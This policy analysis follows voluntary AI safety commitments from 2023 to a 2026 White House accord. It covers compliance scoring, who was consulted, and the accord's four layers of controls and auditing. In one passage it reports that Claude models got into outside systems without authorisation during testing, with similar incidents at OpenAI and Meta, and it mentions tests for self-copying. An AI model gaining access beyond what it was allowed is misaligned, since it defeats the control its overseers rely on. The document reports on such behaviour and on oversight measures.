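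A company earned a point only if documents it had published itself by December 31, 2024 contained enough evidence. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. Two authors separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

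The average score was 53%. The four companies from the May meeting took the top four places: OpenAI with 83.3%, Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta followed with 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The table shows the results for each commitment.

| Commitment | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
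|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Model-weight security | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Watermarking | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
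| Help with major problems | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |

The paper gives two averages for model-weight security, 17% and 22.9%. They differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed score tables but zero in the written list of results. The lower figure is probably right, because it fits the paper's statements that 11 companies scored zero and that none got full marks.

Some of the scores are generous. Companies that made no image or audio models automatically passed on watermarking, though the eight that made them still averaged about 84%. Every company got a point for belonging to a forum on safety standards, because all 16 had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though, according to the paper, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection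 of child sexual exploitation.

No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand what AI is and how it affects them. This was one of the few promises aimed directly at the public, and it would have cost far less than most of the others. Still, seven companies reported on their models' societal risks and only five on safety evaluations, for example, so the results do not suggest that companies kept their safety promises while neglecting the ethics researchers' concerns.

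### What a low score means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, and does not necessarily mean that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights carefully without saying how, since a full description could help a thief. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low scores on rewards for reporting weaknesses, because a reward works only if people know about it.

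A point can also overstate the effect of the commitments, because the company might have done the same thing without them. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and the paper attributes this to the market, where companies like to advertise their products' abilities. It recommends that companies regularly report what they have changed because of the commitments, so that those changes can be separated from ordinary business.

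The success of the four May guests is also hard to interpret. A supporter of the meeting could credit Harris's pressure, and a critic could say the four had helped to write promises they would find easy to keep. The commitments were also better suited to companies that build the most advanced models. Several later signatories mostly did not develop their own models and had few weights to protect. The four also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks. Amazon and Meta, which had not been at the May meeting, joined the forum in 2024 and outscored everyone else outside the original four.

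These scores also can't show how the promises would have differed if other groups had been invited. They measure how well companies kept the promises they made, and there is no version negotiated with civil rights groups or unions to compare them with. The promises didn't require companies to pay artists or consult unions, so a company could score 100% without doing either.

Earlier assessments found similarly mixed results. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories to report their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders. Hindi (2024), in *Hickok*, reported that Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, saw some good practices but thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy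 AI.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more specific. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding bug reports excluded problems with the models themselves, and that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyberattack abilities, which might be a precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for its rewards. OpenAI may have improved the scheme by then, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a more lenient standard. Stein-Perlman had complained that even a very narrow scheme could satisfy the wording of the promise.

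The scoring uses evidence only up to the end of 2024, so it doesn't cover how the companies have handled the far more capable models they released in 2025 and 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated it in full since.

### The executive order

The administration's next major step was Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, which covered more of what the critics had asked for. It dealt with discrimination and the displacement of workers as well as misuse, according to Fortune (2023). It also required the developers of the most powerful systems to give the government their safety test results, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The companies had offered to share information in July, but the order made it a legal duty.

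Biden had heard from more people by then. Before aides drafted the order, he had questioned both technology executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings, a separate article in Fortune (2023) reported. The advocates may well have helped widen the order, but it could have gone further than the July text even without the extra meetings, because a president can tell federal agencies to act on discrimination without Google's consent. By July 2024, agencies reported that they had completed every action due within 270 days, according to the White House.

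President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and soon signed another, which called for AI "free from ideological bias" and did not mention discrimination by AI systems, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation left the July 2023 commitments in place. Those commitments were weaker than the order, but they may have outlasted it because they never depended on who was president.

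The commitments were voluntary, so keeping them depended on the companies. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments, including those on bias and discrimination, from the web page where it tracked its promises. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company still followed them and that the deletion was a mistake it was fixing. In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing an account of how it was meeting its commitments.

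## Did later AI policy meetings draw the same objection?

Congress drew the same objection within months. On September 13, 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine "AI Insight Forums" on how Congress might regulate the technology. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 reported guests. That count is a little high because it includes Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who had left those jobs years earlier. The article counted only three researchers or advocates for users. That count is also generous, since one of the three was Jack Clark of Anthropic, an AI company.

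### The Senate forum

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complained publicly about the lack of researchers and academics, though she was a guest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was glad that Congress was consulting people but thought the first forum would set the tone for the rest. "We don't let the fox design the henhouse," he told The Daily Beast. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it a myth that only the people who build AI understand it well enough to inform regulation. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, wrote that this was the room to assemble for staffers who "want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities", according to Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding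 A.I*.

Schumer replied in a Senate speech, "We have a balanced and diverse group at the table." *Tech giants, civil society groups clash over AI forum* (Love, 2023) also quotes him as admitting that many voices were missing and that senators wanted to hear from them. It was fair to call the group diverse, since it included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild, but "balanced" is hard to defend when more than half the guests ran, or used to run, technology companies.

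The forum improved on the May meeting in one way, because Raji and the union leaders were in the room with the executives and could contradict them. But senators could only submit written questions, not question the guests directly, and Schumer kept out the press and the public. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused the "tech billionaires" of lobbying behind closed doors, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, found it ridiculous for monopolists to tell senators how to shape the rules.

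People with quite different interests now felt left out too. Triveni Gandhi of the software company Dataiku told Lazzaro she wanted Congress to hear from smaller AI firms, "not just goliaths". Creative Commons, which promotes the free sharing of creative work, organised a letter pointing out that the forum had no artists who use generative AI. These artists might well have disagreed with those who wanted payment for training data, so choosing which artists to invite would not have been simple.

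After the nine forums, Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. The AI Now Institute responded that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" and diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. It wanted enforceable law requiring companies to show their products were safe before release. It also feared that the roadmap's proposed $32 billion for AI research would strengthen the companies that own the computing infrastructure.

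This statement contains objections to both the participants and the outcome. The charge of stalling is harder to prove, because it holds only if Congress would otherwise have acted. Hawley and a Democratic colleague, Richard Blumenthal, had a licensing proposal for AI companies ready, but even some critics of the industry disliked it. Venkatasubramanian worried that licences would favour the big firms that could afford them.

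### Trump's AI Action Plan

President Trump's AI Action Plan, a national strategy published in July 2025, drew a harsher version of the complaint. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said it "was written by and for tech billionaires" and put corporate interests ahead of people already affected by AI. Her claim about authorship is not literally true, since the plan came from officials, but some of them had come from the investment side of the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that the work involved David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

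Vice President JD Vance made the administration's case at an event for the plan, saying that the United States had the best hardware and software but could not rest on that advantage. "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders," he added. Officials who accept this argument for light regulation have a reason to listen to the people building AI, but it doesn't give them a reason to listen to those people more than to workers or patients, who also stand to lose from bad policy.

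The administration kept turning to company leaders in 2026. In March it named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle to a council that advises on AI and other technologies, according to *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026). In August it invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other large companies to review a finished framework for voluntary oversight, according to *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* (Schwartz and Palazzolo). That month the complaint about exclusion came from inside the industry, where smaller AI labs were unhappy that Washington was keeping its AI rulebook private, according to Fortune (2026).

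### The 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met technology executives over lunch at the White House. Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long without the signatures. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

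The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing at companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or getting into other systems in unintended ways.
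2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Recent disclosures by AI companies prompted the wording about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents.

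Large companies already have much the same arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and an audit committee of the board. Financial auditors work to detailed public standards, and the law punishes serious failures. The accord, by contrast, has no penalties, and the signatories are to develop the safety standards themselves at regular meetings. Trump called the document "morally binding". The only reference to anything more binding is a line, quoted in WNYC's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. According to the same report, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

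### Who wrote the accord

Zuckerberg wasn't invited to the May 2023 meeting, but by several accounts he was the main author of the 2026 accord. The idea came from his conversation with Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) on the news site Semafor. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support among the other guests.

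Gold relied on one source familiar with the matter, and two more confirmed the story. Politico then confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of the five said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026). The sources are all anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but the account is probably right in outline because two newsrooms reached it.

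This is much clearer evidence of company influence than anything known about 2023. An executive supplied the first draft of a White House document about his own industry, and the president signed it within days. It still doesn't prove regulatory capture, because Trump had promised the same day that he would "never stifle" AI and might have settled for voluntary measures no matter who wrote the first draft.

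The choice of author may have mattered among the companies too. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that several chief executives, including Amodei, had called for AI development to slow down after the hacking incidents, while Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from those calls. None of the accord's four layers requires anyone to slow down. Amodei signed, but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

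### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six signatories. The companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They will also announce by then how they plan to put the technical controls in place, and they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The promise on board committees is weaker, since each company only "will aim" to have one meet by the end of January to review compliance.

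The dates make the accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on January 1 or it doesn't. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out on December 6 that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also picks its own auditor, who will start before the minimum standards are due.

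### What supporters and critics said

Supporters saw the accord as quick agreement in an industry that had been quarrelling over safety. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Huang argued that safety is how companies earn trust (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vance again praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California and a more detached supporter, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in making models safer.

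The critics mostly attacked self-regulation and hardly mentioned the guest list. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" and expected incidents like the recent hacking to have worse consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Critics quoted by the left-leaning outlets Truthout and Common Dreams made similar arguments. Walker (2026), in *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord*, reports warnings that self-regulation would not prevent disastrous mistakes, and Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) covers calls for stronger action.

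Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, came nearest to the older objection. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argues that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His complaint is about who sets the agenda, but his remedy would be a stronger outside authority, which inviting more people to the lunch would not provide.

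The change of emphasis since 2023 makes sense. Biden's officials had said they wanted to hear from everyone, so critics could hold them to it. Trump openly praised self-policing, so complaining about invitations would have missed the larger point. The hacking incidents probably also shifted attention from discrimination and surveillance to loss of control, where critics were asking for enforcement.

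### The accord and the July 2023 commitments

Both documents are voluntary and share some signatories, but they otherwise differ a good deal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023 and Nvidia joined that September, while xAI signed only the accord.

| | July 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Officials and companies together; who drafted what is unknown | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials, by anonymous accounts |
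| Consultation | 20 governments; separate meetings with civil society about risks | Nobody outside government and industry in the reported drafting |
| Content | Eight promises, including testing for discrimination, privacy research and watermarks | Four layers of control, aimed at dangerous abilities and models that act in unintended ways |
| Checking | Some outside testing and public reports; no auditor | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
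| Deadlines | None | None at first; later December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
| Penalties | None | None |

The accord leaves out almost all of the concerns that ethics researchers and unions raised in 2023. None of its four layers mentions discrimination, privacy or workers, all of which the July 2023 commitments at least mentioned. This may be partly because a narrower group wrote the accord, and partly because of Trump's own policy, since his earlier executive order on AI had also left out discrimination.

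The accord provides for stronger checks than the July 2023 commitments, at least on paper. It requires an outsider to examine whether a company's controls work, while the 2023 text was vague about outside testing. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the four layers do not include a public report. Researchers could score the 2023 commitments because companies had published something about their work. Anyone who tries to score the accord should be able to find out whether Google has hired an auditor, but may never learn what the auditor found.
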